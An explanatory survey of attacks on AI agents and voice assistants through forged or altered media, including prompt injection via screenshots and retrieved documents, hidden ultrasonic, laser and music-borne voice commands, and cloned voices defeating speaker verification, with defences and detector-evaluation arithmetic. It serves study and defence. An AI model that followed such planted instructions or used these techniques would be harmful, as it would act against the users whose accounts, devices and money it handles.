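# Synthetic and altered audio, images and documents as attacks on AI agents

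## How AI agents take in sound, screens and documents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on somebody's behalf, such as by clicking, buying, sending email or running code. It needs outside material to do this, such as a caller's voice, a web page, an invoice or a product photo. Strangers make much of this material, and an attacker can forge or alter any of it. Some fakes, such as a cloned voice, also fool people. Others are made only for machines, and a person who heard or saw them would notice nothing odd. Researchers first studied these attacks on the voice assistants in phones and smart speakers, and have since moved on to agents that operate a whole computer.

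Such agents are now consumer products. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported on December 2 that OpenAI had opened its Dots, agents inside ChatGPT, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Since the September launch, only people on a $100 plan had been able to use them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), a Dot works on its own cloud computer and browses the web, sends email and makes purchases through the accounts its user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

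Meta released its AI agent, Muse, on September 8. It can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent*). By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), an engineer's account of the system, Sheasha acknowledges that attackers will sometimes reach the agent through the data it reads, and says Meta designed Muse on that assumption. The company offers up to $130,000 for a report of a successful prompt injection (an attacker's instruction placed in the model's input) that affects a single user.

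### Speech

A microphone produces thousands of numbers for every second of sound, which a language model cannot use directly. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of audio agents, distinguishes three ways to turn these numbers into input the model can use.

The oldest way for an agent to take in speech is to transcribe it first. Speech recognition software cuts the sound into short slices, measures how much energy each slice holds at each pitch, and works out the most likely words. The language model then receives plain text. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this design a cascade and says its main advantage is that engineers can read the transcript and find the stage where something went wrong. The design also adds delay, passes early errors to later stages, and loses tone of voice and overlapping speech.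 That loss affects security too, because "Cancel the order" reads the same in a plain transcript whether it came from the owner, a child or the television.

The other two ways skip the transcript. An audio-language model takes sound directly as input. In some of these models, a neural network called an encoder summarises each stretch of sound as a list of numbers, called a vector. A small trained adapter then converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for words. Other models replace the sound with units from a fixed learned inventory and handle these units much as they handle pieces of words. Omni models accept any medium. Qwen3-Omni, one of the examples in *M* (2026), a paper on running such models efficiently, has one component that takes in all the inputs and produces text, and a second that turns the result into speech.

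A model that takes in sound directly can use cues that a transcript omits, including cues to who is speaking, but Xu and colleagues note that its internal decisions are harder to inspect. A text-based safety filter has no text to check until the model has responded. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that use features of the sound that would not appear in a transcript.

Timing is also a difficulty, because the newest voice systems listen while they talk and can begin preparing an action before the speaker has finished the sentence. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation of someone's words becomes a stored memory, a plan or an executable request. If a check finishes after that point, the system has to reverse what it has already done, which is not always possible.

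Anyone who can get sound to the microphone can use this path, such as a person in the room, a caller, or the maker of a video that is playing. Some assistants try to judge whether speech was meant for them before they act on it, which helps with background chatter but much less against somebody who is deliberately addressing the device.

### Screenshots

A computer-use agent operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. It works in a loop:

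1. Ordinary software captures the screen as an image.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images as input alongside text, receives the image together with the user's task and a record of the steps so far. An encoder has cut the picture into small patches and turned each patch into a vector.
3. The model writes out one action, such as a click at a certain position or a line of typing.
4. The software carries out the action, captures the screen again, and returns to the second step until the model reports that the task is finished.

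The weakness lies in the first step, taking the screenshot. An operating system tracks which program drew each window, and a browser keeps its address bar separate from the page, but a screenshot reduces everything to pixels. In the screenshot, a bank's real button, an advertisement and a paragraph from a stranger's email differ only in position and appearance, and whoever designed the advertisement or wrote the email had some control over both. An attacker therefore only needs to get something displayed, which advertisers, sellers with a product listing, and anyone who leaves a comment or sends a message can do without breaking into anything.

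### Retrieval

Language models know nothing about a company's internal files or last week's news, so developers let them look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation the system answers a question from documents that it first fetches. Beforehand, it splits the collection into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which turns the passage into a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question comes in, the system embeds the question too and scores every passage *d* against the question *q*, usually with the cosine of the angle between them:

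similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

It then copies the few highest-scoring passages into the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Pictures and recordings can be retrieved the same way. In *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, students build a version that searches a collection of text, images and audio, then gives the language model image descriptions and audio transcripts along with the written passages.

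The formula scores items by closeness of meaning and has no term for truth, authorship or date, so a fabricated report on the right subject can score as high as a real one. The usual test of a retriever does not detect this either, since it measures how often the right item appears among the first few results, on the assumption that the items in the collection are genuine. Anyone who can add to the collection can therefore try to influence the answer. That means nearly everyone if the system searches the open web, while for an internal system it may include any employee, or any customer whose complaint is added to the files.

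### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in sound, screens and documents as part of a single sequence of tokens, the small units into which the system converts all its input (engineers use the word loosely for the vectors from sound and images too). That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier reasoning, one after another.

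In conventional software, a programmer can prevent this kind of mixing by sending a database its command and the customer's data separately. The database will then never run the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, so developers label the text instead. Special markers called role tags show whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Developers also train the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which higher-level instructions override lower-level ones (*Seeing Through Conflicts*, 2026). The model is supposed to treat text from a tool, such as a fetched web page, as information, never as a command.

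Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role labels determine how a model internally represents text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label.

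This confusion was also correlated with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most.

The labels and the training do have some effect. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a standard command planted in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of trials on every model except one, where it succeeded in 26%. The reason for these low rates is disputed. Ye and colleagues argue that models have largely memorised what known attacks look like, and they point to human testers who routinely get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, good results against known attacks are weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

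*Seeing Through Conflicts* notes that work on the instruction hierarchy has dealt mostly with text-only models, although instructions can also arrive inside an image. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), six vision-language models almost always followed an instruction presented as a picture of text when it was the only instruction. When a typed instruction contradicted it, the models were more likely to follow the typed one, by a factor ranging from 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 for Kimi-K2.6. The paper builds a defence on this preference, but the preference is only a tendency that varies between models, so it can't replace a security boundary.

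### Forged identity, false evidence and planted instructions

Attackers can exploit all this in three ways, and the differences decide which defences have any chance.

A *forged identity* makes the system mistake the attacker for somebody with authority. For example, an attacker might use a cloned voice to ask a bank's phone system for a transfer, following the proper channel and form for such a request.

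*False evidence* misleads an agent about the facts without giving it new instructions, so the agent still does the job its owner gave it. For example, an attacker might send a photo edited to show a smashed parcel to an agent that handles refunds, or add an invented report to a collection that an agent consults.

A *planted instruction* is a command that a third party places in a page, picture or recording that the model was only supposed to process. When the model follows the command, security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not need to impersonate anyone, and everything else in the file may be true.

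Many audio and image attacks use an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that alters a model's output but that people barely notice, if at all. The same technique can make one voice pass for another, make a model misidentify a picture, or carry a hidden command.

Wang and colleagues give a compact formula for failures of authority in audio agents. From a sound *x* in a context *c*, the system estimates who the source is, ŝ, and whom the speech addresses, d̂. A policy *P* then decides whether to permit the requested operation *u*:

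â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)  and  a* = P(s*, d*, u, c)

Here s* and d* are the true source and addressee. Security fails when â is "yes" and a* is "no", meaning that the system permits something it would have refused given the true source and addressee. This definition covers forged identities, planted instructions and accidents, such as an assistant mistaking a bystander's remark for a request. It doesn't cover false evidence, such as a fake photo that leads an agent to send money to a swindler, because the right user may have made the request and the policy may rightly allow it.

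### Who produced this, is it genuine, and may it give orders?

A defence can try to answer any of these questions about a piece of media, and most defences answer only one.

Speaker verification checks who is speaking by scoring how closely a voice matches a sample from the person the speaker claims to be. The source of a picture or document can be checked with a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file that records where it came from and how it changed.

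Anti-spoofing tools check whether speech came live from a human or was replayed, synthesised or converted. Media forensics is the wider set of methods for telling whether software generated or edited an image, recording or video.

Whether an agent should follow instructions in a file depends on the file's role in the conversation and on what the user has allowed. Nothing in the file can settle this, so the people who design and run the agent have to decide.

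Checking whether an image, recording or document is genuine does not settle whether an agent should follow the instructions in it. An unedited photograph of a real sign passes every forensic test, but the instruction on the sign has no authority over the agent. An advertisement with a valid signature from a well-known company has no more authority than any other advertisement. Conversely, a user who cannot speak may give orders through a synthetic voice. An anti-spoofing tool would flag the voice, but the user has every right to give the orders. Xu and colleagues make the related point that a voice agent's accurate recognition of what somebody said does not establish that the resulting action was authorised.

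### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal was reached, so it depends on how that goal is defined. Ye and colleagues counted a web-page attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the secret file. Counting any reply that goes along with the planted text would give a higher rate for the same agent. A white-box attack uses the target model's internal weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial products, while a black-box attack does not use them. White-box results are still worrying for closed products because an attack built on one model can work on another, which is called attack transfer. A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can keep trying. At 2% per attempt, fifty independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success.

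Detectors need different measures. Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm above some threshold, so they can make two kinds of error. *PVDetector* (2026) defines the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, as the fraction of harmless inputs that the detector flags as attacks. The miss rate is the fraction of attacks that it passes as harmless. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The equal error rate, the standard measure in research on speaker verification and anti-spoofing, is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

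AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at each threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A deployed detector, however, has to use a specific threshold. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a detector named Jev had a better AUC than both versions of another detector, Prompt Guard, but missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold.

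These measures leave out how rare attacks are, which is the most common reason they mislead. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless files and misses 5% of attacks, then in a set of 10,000 files containing 10 attacks, it would flag about 500 harmless files and 9 or 10 attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Harmless files | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

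The detector catches nine or ten of the attacks but also raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. An agent that takes fifty screenshots per task reaches ten thousand screenshots in two hundred tasks. If the agent asked its user about every alarm, the user would see about fifty false ones for each attack and would probably soon start approving them without looking.

The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use, gives the precision, meaning the share of alarms that are real:

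precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false alarm rate. With *p* at one in a thousand, *f* has to fall to about one in a thousand before even half the alarms are real. This is why *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests detectors that screen everything an agent's tools return, treats results at a very low false alarm rate as the ones that matter.

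Real detectors raise many false alarms when attacks are rare, as the arithmetic predicts. Abbasi and colleagues tested one that looks for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's actions, and its AUC was 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. The false alarm rate can also jump when the harmless inputs change. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report a prompt injection detector with an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 on test data like its training data. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught. The same detector flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use.

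Published tests rarely come close to such conditions. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none varied that share. A detector's good score may also depend on training and testing it on the same benchmark. One of their detectors reached an AUC of 0.996 that way, but did no better than guessing on the same test benchmark when they trained it on a different one.

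## Hidden voice commands to phones and smart speakers

The first smart speakers carried out requests from almost anyone whose voice reached them. Their makers relied on walls and locked doors to keep strangers out of earshot, and on owners to hear any command nobody in the household had given. Both protections failed in 2017, and the first failure required only a television.

### Commands from the television

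In January 2017, a presenter in San Diego reported on a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The presenter mentioned the request on air, and viewers complained that their own Amazon Echo speakers had then tried to order dollhouses. In April, Burger King deliberately triggered viewers' speakers with an advertisement. An actor spoke the wake phrase of Google's assistant (the words that make a device start listening for a request) and asked about the company's best-known burger. Viewers' Google Home speakers read out the burger's Wikipedia article, which pranksters soon edited to list invented ingredients. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the recording, but Burger King then aired re-recorded versions that triggered them again.

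Amazon, which advertises Alexa on television, adopted audio fingerprinting. It makes a compact summary, or fingerprint, of an advertisement before it airs, and an Echo that picks up its wake word ignores the sound if it matches a stored fingerprint. For broadcasts that Amazon has not seen in advance, its servers check whether the same sound is arriving from several homes at once. These checks work well against advertisements, but they can't catch a recording that Amazon has no copy of and that plays in only one home.

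### Ultrasound

Anyone in the room could hear the Burger King advertisement and tell the speaker to stop. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead sent commands as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. They tested 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana, and nearly all of them responded. The team started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi.

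An attacker needs a suitable loudspeaker near the device, but does not need to touch the device or get its owner to do anything. Siri also compared the wake phrase with the iPhone owner's voice, so an attacker needed a recording or imitation of that voice to wake the phone.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the longest distance was 175 cm, for an iPhone 4s, and the shortest was 2 cm. An Amazon Echo responded at 165 cm. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported the same finding that month and reached 2 to 3 metres with an Android phone and an Echo. Background noise also reduced recognition. Zhang and colleagues found that an Apple Watch recognised an inaudible command every time at office noise levels, but in only 80% of trials with café noise and 30% with street noise. They took most of their measurements on a laboratory table with the microphone facing the loudspeaker, which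 made the attack easier, but they expected stronger equipment to extend the range.

The weakness lies in how a microphone works. It turns the pressure of a sound wave into a voltage, and an amplifier strengthens the voltage. A filter then removes everything above the range of human hearing, and a converter turns what is left into numbers for the speech recogniser. Ideally the voltage would be strictly proportional to the pressure. In real hardware it is only roughly so, and Zhang and colleagues model the difference with one extra term:

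output = A·s + B·s²

Here *s* is the incoming sound, *A* is the ordinary amplification and *B* is the strength of the distortion. The squared term hardly matters when the sound is quiet, but when it is loud, the squaring creates new tones, including ones at the differences between the original frequencies. Two tones can both be too high to hear while the difference between them falls within the range of speech. Because the distortion happens before the signal reaches the filter, the filter removes the ultrasound but lets the new, lower sound through as if somebody had spoken.

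The hardware therefore matters more than the assistant. iPhones running the same Siri differed widely in how far away the attack worked, while two identical iPhone SEs gave similar results. The recogniser still had some effect, since on the same iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm and Google's voice search from only 16 cm. The iPhone 6 Plus accepted no commands, and its assistant woke only when the loudspeaker was 2 cm away.

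### Light

Ultrasound attacks have limited range because the attacker's loudspeaker also distorts the signal, making the hidden command audible in the room if the power is turned up. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, put the best range until then at about 7.6 metres in open space. They avoided this limit by using light instead of sound. They had discovered that the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as though it were sound, so a laser aimed at the microphone opening can deliver a voice command.

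Researchers opened up a microphone to find out why it responded to light. Light that reached the chip inside produced an electrical signal, which stopped when they covered the chip with opaque resin. The microphone still responded when the beam hit its membrane, probably because the light made the membrane move.

All 17 devices the team tested were vulnerable. The team counted an attack as successful only when the device recognised all the test commands three times in a row. A Google Home and an Echo Plus met that standard at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor, while the three phones managed only 5 to 10 metres. From a bell tower, the team also controlled a Google Home 75 metres away, on a fourth-floor window sill behind closed double glazing. Recognition can fail abruptly as distance increases. A Google Home Mini recognised nearly every command at 20 metres and none at 27.

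The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim. An owner in the room may notice the spot of light, the device's indicator lights or its spoken reply.

The damage an attacker could do depended on what the owner had connected to the speaker. Sugawara and colleagues found that smart speakers would not make purchases for an unfamiliar voice but would unlock a front door. Some locks required a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before requiring the owner's phone, but Google let lock makers decide whether to limit attempts. The popular lock the team tested had no limit, and a program that kept guessing PINs eventually opened the door.

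### The victim's own loudspeaker

Both of these attacks require someone to bring special equipment within range or sight. The attack in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) needs no such equipment because it plays inaudible commands through a loudspeaker the victim already owns. The attacker hides the sound in an app, a web page or a video and has to persuade the victim to open it. A phone can then play a command to its own microphone, or a television can play one to a nearby phone.

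Ten of 17 devices carried out commands played through their own speakers, and six others carried out commands played by a second device. Only the iPhone 6 Plus resisted both.

The attack has many limitations. The volume has to be fairly high, and nobody can be using the target device or they may notice. When the sound comes from the target's own speaker, there is time for only a very short command, because the assistant turns that speaker down once it wakes. When a phone played the sound to another device, the reliable range was under 10 cm, though the larger loudspeakers in laptops, televisions and cars reached further. With café-level noise, a command from a second device succeeded in 40% of trials. Most assistants also answer aloud, and only three iPhone models could be attacked from their own speakers in complete silence. Xia and colleagues add in their presentation of the work that some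 young children can hear the signal.

So remote delivery was much less reliable. It could still be useful to an attacker at scale, since one popular video reaches far more phones than a person with a loudspeaker can, and only a few of those phones need to be in the right place.

### Defences at the microphone

The most direct fix is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. The filter in existing devices comes after the components that cause the distortion, so it doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues recommended better microphones and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as an example.

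Xia and colleagues later worked out why the iPhone 6 Plus resists hidden commands. Its amplifier is weak, so the output stays proportional to the input until the sound is very loud. But a weak amplifier also makes quiet speech harder to recognise. When a command was played at the level of a soft voice, the 6 Plus never recognised it from 20 cm or more, while the iPhone X and XR recognised it every time from 50 cm. Later iPhones use stronger amplifiers, and Xia and colleagues suspect that Apple made the change to improve recognition of quiet speech. If so, the change that improved Siri also made iPhones vulnerable to hidden commands again.

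Zhang and colleagues also propose keeping the sensitive microphone and adding a component ahead of the filter. The component would detect ultrasound that carries a voice, compute the voice signal it will produce in the recording, and subtract that signal. Real speech would be unaffected because it has no counterpart in the ultrasound.

Software can also look for signs of an attack in the recording, because a voice produced by the microphone's distortion differs slightly from one that arrived as ordinary sound. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the difference. It sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, but only seven were attacks, and every recording contained the same wake phrase in a synthetic voice. A detector that missed a third of all attacks would still catch seven out of seven about 6% of the time. Xia and colleagues report that an attacker can shape a signal to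 evade detectors of this type. Their own detector checks for a near-ultrasonic copy of the voice, which must be present for the attack to work. It made no errors, but it was tested only in simulation because the makers of the assistants do not open their software to outsiders.

Comparing recordings from several microphones is harder to evade because it relies on how sound travels through a room. Ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound, so differences in loudness between microphones reveal it. EarArray, a system that uses these differences, detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). Light is in principle even easier to detect, because a narrow beam hits one microphone while a voice reaches them all. A wider beam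 could cover several microphones at once, so Sugawara and colleagues also suggest an opaque barrier that blocks light but lets sound travel around it.

Makers could add the software checks through an update, but barriers and new microphones protect only new devices. Comparing signals between microphones works only on devices that have several.

Published tests show little sign that manufacturers adopted any of these defences. Every device in the laser study had more than one microphone, and each carried out commands that only one microphone had picked up. Four years after the laser findings became public, 16 of 17 devices failed Xia and colleagues' test. In *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), UTSA's announcement of that work, Chen said the flaw lay in microphone design and manufacturers would need to address it. She advised users to wear earphones, among other measures, because their sound is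 too faint to reach the microphone. *SUAD* (2025) sent inaudible commands through solid surfaces and activated the assistants on six smartphones in more than 89.8% of attempts. Its defence blocked over 98% of such commands. The protections that reached customers were fingerprints of known broadcasts and, on phones, a check of the owner's voice that covered only the wake phrase.

### Commands disguised as music

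All the microphone defences check the signal for physical anomalies. Music from an ordinary loudspeaker has none, and it can also carry commands. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that a speech recogniser transcribed a command while people still heard a song.

This exploits the recogniser, not the microphone. The software finds the most likely words by scoring how well each unit of speech fits the sound. An adversarial perturbation can raise the scores of the units in the attacker's command without producing anything a person would take for a voice. When Yuan and colleagues removed the song and kept only the sound they had added, the recogniser no longer found the command, so the song must have been supplying part of it.

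The attack was white-box, against an open recogniser called Kaldi. The team played altered songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi, which transcribed the command in 60% to 96% of trials, depending on the command and the loudspeaker. The attack transferred unevenly to other recognisers. Two of three commands always worked on two products from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech recognition company, while the third worked 66% of the time on one product and never on the other. None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech, an open recogniser with a different design.

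Yuan and colleagues also asked 204 people to listen, and none of them made out any word of a command. About 65% heard something abnormal in the versions made to be played over the air, but 40% attributed it to the loudspeaker or compared it to radio noise.

The most successful defence in that study transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once at reduced quality. Reducing the quality usually disrupts a finely tuned perturbation but leaves speech recognisable, so a mismatch between the transcripts suggests an attack. The defence cut the success rate of attack songs played over the air to 8%, while the recogniser still understood 91% of legitimate input. That error rate is high for everyday use, since someone who gives twenty commands a day would have about two wrongly flagged. The experiments were also preliminary, and attackers who knew about the check could try to build songs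 that survive it.

For years there were good reasons to doubt that such attacks threatened commercial products. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* that earlier attacks often transfer poorly to recognisers whose inner workings are secret, and that defences increasingly stop them. Protopopov (2026) writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear the attacks that still work when played over the air.

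*Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attack and reports a 100% success rate over the air against Gemini, Alexa and Doubao, the assistant of the Chinese company ByteDance. Results were similar for audio files sent directly to five commercial speech recognition services. An earlier method had also reached 100% over the air, so the main advance was that people noticed the commands less often. Of 200 participants, 55.6% took the altered music for ordinary audio, over 20 percentage points more than with existing methods. Speech was detected in it by 10.37%, compared with more than 43% for the earlier method used as a baseline.

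The remaining listeners, more than four in ten, thought something was off, but they had been asked to judge the audio. Someone cooking dinner with the radio on may be less likely to notice. Even people who notice a strange noise may not realise that a device has received a command. The listeners in 2018 who blamed the loudspeaker, for example, would have had no reason to check their phones.

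## Cloned voices against systems that recognise the speaker

Hidden commands do the most harm on a device that obeys any voice. One remedy is to have the device recognise its owner's voice, as several banks already do with telephone customers. But software can now copy a voice. According to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), some tools need only a few seconds of recorded speech, and many are publicly available and require no expertise.

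### How a system recognises a voice

Speaker verification starts with enrolment, when the customer records some speech, often a set phrase. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns the recording into a voice embedding, a vector that describes the voice. The encoder computes features for each short slice of sound, then pools them over the whole recording. Pooling removes most of what changes from moment to moment, such as the words, and keeps what stays constant, such as the quality that a person's throat and mouth give to every sound.

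Engineers train the encoder on recordings of many people. One widely used method gives each person in the training data a reference vector and minimises this quantity for every recording:

loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

Here θ is the angle between the recording's embedding and the reference vector of the person speaking, and each θⱼ is the angle to another speaker's reference vector. The constant *s* sets the scale. The margin *m* makes the correct angle count as larger than it is, so training moves each recording's embedding clearly closer to its own speaker's vector than to anyone else's. As a result, people outside the training data also tend to get well-separated embeddings.

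When a caller claims to be the customer, the system computes an embedding of the new speech and measures its cosine similarity to the enrolled one, much as a retrieval system compares a question with a passage. A caller who scores above a threshold passes. The score comes with no explanation, as Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpeakerLLM*, so a rejected customer can't tell whether the cause was a passing noise, an echoing room or a real mismatch between voices.

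As with any detector, a higher threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine callers. Suppose a bank tests its system on ten calls from a customer, and they score 0.91, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.43. Ten strangers who claim to be that customer score 0.58, 0.47, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.04.

| Threshold | Customer's calls rejected | Strangers' calls accepted |
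|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 10%, which is the system's equal error rate. A bank worried about fraud would choose a higher threshold. The maker of a smart speaker, which has to recognise people across a noisy kitchen, would choose a lower one.

Suppose a clone of the customer's voice scores 0.72. It passes at all three thresholds. A threshold of 0.73 would stop it, but would also reject five of the customer's ten genuine calls.

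The encoder is vulnerable to clones because it was trained to tell people apart, not to tell human speech from synthetic speech, and a good clone reproduces the features it measures. In an earlier paper also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) reported results for the reference verifier used by the organisers of ASVspoof, a series of competitions in detecting fake speech. Its equal error rate was 5% when the impostors were other humans and much higher when they were fakes.

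### Telling live speech from fakes

Anti-spoofing systems have to detect several kinds of attack. In a replay attack, someone plays back a recording of the real person. Speech synthesis turns text into speech in the victim's voice, and voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. A bank can make replay harder by asking for a different phrase on every call, since the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of it. This doesn't help against speech synthesis, which can produce any phrase.

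An anti-spoofing detector resembles a speaker verifier but looks for signs of synthetic speech, which often has small irregularities that a human vocal tract would not produce. The detector computes features from the sound, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of real and fake speech turns them into a score. Most of the best recent detectors get these features from a large model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, pretrained on huge amounts of ordinary speech. Teams often average the scores of several detectors.

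A liveness check looks for signs that a person is physically present at the microphone. *How you can a-Void a voice spoofing attack* describes one built by researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. It relies on differences between a live voice and a voice from a loudspeaker. This suits a smart speaker, because a distant attacker has to play the fake through a loudspeaker in the room. It is much less useful on a telephone line, where an attacker can feed the fake straight into the call.

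A system that needs to know both who is speaking and whether the speech is genuine can require callers to pass two checks, but wrongful rejections then add up. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of genuine callers and the anti-spoofing detector 3%, the two together reject about 8%, provided their errors are unrelated. Other systems merge the two scores into one, or train a single model to choose between three answers: the enrolled speaker, another person, or a fake. Engineers call all these designs spoofing-aware speaker verification.

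### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

The fifth ASVspoof competition, held in 2024, is the most thorough public test of these defences, with entries from 53 teams. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions, while this one used genuine speech from nearly 2,000 people who had read audiobooks on their own equipment. Contributors produced fakes with 32 methods and tuned many of them against stand-in verifiers and detectors. Teams trained their systems on eight of the methods and checked them on eight more. The organisers kept the other 16 for the final test, which contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. Seven of those 16 methods included adversarial perturbations aimed at the verifier, the detector or both.

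Among teams that used only the supplied training data, the lowest equal error rate was 8.61%. With models pre-trained on other speech, the lowest was 2.59%. Two older detectors that had done well on previous ASVspoof data had equal error rates of 29% and 36%.

Even an equal error rate of 2.59% is high for a bank, because it means about 2,600 false alarms for every 100,000 genuine calls. The winning detector would also have needed adjustment before it could work at all. An equal error rate uses a threshold chosen after the answers are known, while a bank has to fix its threshold in advance. At the organisers' fixed threshold of about −0.64, the winner accepted every fake, because its scores were on a different scale and all lay between 0 and 1. Wang, Delgado and colleagues later showed that a simple conversion of the scores greatly improved the results. The third-placed team had calibrated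 its scores from the start, and its detector, which had an equal error rate of 3.42%, also did well at the fixed threshold.

A second track tested identity and genuineness together. The organisers assumed that 5% of attempts were fakes and about 1% came from other people, and that accepting the wrong caller cost ten times as much as rejecting the right one. This gives the following score, where lower is better:

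cost = 1.58 × (share of genuine users rejected) + 0.16 × (share of human impostors accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

Lower scores are better, and a system that accepted everyone would score 1. The organisers' verifier scored 0.69 without anti-spoofing, and adding one of the older detectors barely improved it, to 0.68. The best entry trained only on the supplied data scored 0.28, and the best entry with pre-trained models scored 0.08. Anti-spoofing clearly helps when the test data resembles the training data.

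The improvement shrinks on unfamiliar recordings. After the competition, the organisers invited the top five teams that had used pre-trained models to run their detectors on samples from other collections, and four agreed. Each sample contained 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings.

| Source of the recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
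| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone scenario | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from social media and video sites | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Performance dropped because the detectors had adapted to the voices, microphones and fakes of one collection. Better synthesisers cannot explain the drop, since most of the collections tested are older than ASVspoof 5. Broader training helped only partly. When the organisers trained another detector on different mixtures of ASVspoof data, the best mixture still gave an average equal error rate of 11% over 14 test sets, with a range of 1.6% to 25.9%.

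Error rates also vary between synthesis methods within a single collection. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (October 2026) describes a system with an equal error rate of 0.03% on the SpoofCeleb collection and 3.60% on ASVspoof 5. Within ASVspoof 5, the rate ranged from 0.48% on the easiest synthesis method to 7.74% on the hardest. An attacker can choose the method, so the worst figure is more informative than the average.

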